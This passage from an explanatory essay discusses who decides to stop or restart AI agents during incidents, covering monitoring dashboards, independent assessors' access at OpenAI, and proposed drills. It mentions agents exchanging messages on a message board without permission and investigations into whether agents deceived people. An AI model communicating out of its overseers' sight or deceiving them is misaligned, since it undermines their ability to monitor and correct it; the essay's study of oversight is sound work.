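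There is usually more time to decide on a restart than on a shutdown, and a mistaken restart can repeat the whole emergency. An executive may also know more about the company's legal duties and other work that uses the same computers. Researchers with idle experiments have an interest in restarting. Executives have commercial reasons to restart too, so they shouldn't make this decision without a recommendation from safety staff.

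The July 7 restart shows why seniority alone isn't enough. The leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered, so they might have approved the restart too. Before approving a restart, they would need a short written account of what the agents did, what the company has changed and what the responders still don't understand. If such an account had mentioned that agents were exchanging messages without permission, somebody might have asked whether new agents could do the same.

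Outsiders can check some of a company's own findings. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another organization that tests AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may get access to its monitoring systems, staff, data and unreleased models. He welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give assessors the same access as employees. The terms he describes let assessors examine flagged behavior and publish conclusions, but he doesn't mention any right to stop a run or block a restart.

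### How to find out who decides

Nobody measured whether dashboards affected who made the decisions in either incident. The prediction that they would move decisions up to executives in an AI emergency therefore rests on analogy with armies and firms. That analogy fits best where an executive can watch an agent, call the engineer and be held publicly accountable for the result, and least where software stops the agent within seconds.

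In the exercises at the Army War College, officers used AI to plan responses to other crises, so the exercises don't show who would decide in an AI emergency. Companies and governments may have rehearsed AI emergencies without publishing who decided what.

Investigations of real incidents could provide better evidence, but they have mostly examined the AI's behavior. METR's work at OpenAI did not cover how the company's staff had investigated the attack. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to establish, among other things, which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people and whether training had encouraged the behavior. Those findings wouldn't show whether an engineer stopped the agents on her own authority or waited two hours for a vice president to decide.

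That would require a company to record when each serious alert arrived, who could see it, who contacted the responders, who made the decision and when the stop took effect. The record should include false alarms and cases in which an executive watched without intervening, because omitting them would make it as selective as Singer's interviews.

If live monitoring moves decisions upward, responders should wait for senior approval more often after executives get a dashboard, even when the rules let them act alone. The time between alert and stop should also grow, especially for incidents likely to make the news. Researchers would need to compare alerts of similar severity, because a company may buy better dashboards just as its models become more dangerous. If responders still make the stops as quickly as before, while executives concentrate on restarts and public statements, the prediction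 is wrong about stopping, the most important decision in the first hour.

A company could learn some of this sooner by running drills. It could plant a realistic alert in a test run, let executives see the dashboard in a randomly chosen half of the drills, and record who gave the order to stop. The drills would probably understate how often executives would take over in a real emergency, since no ministers or reporters would be calling.
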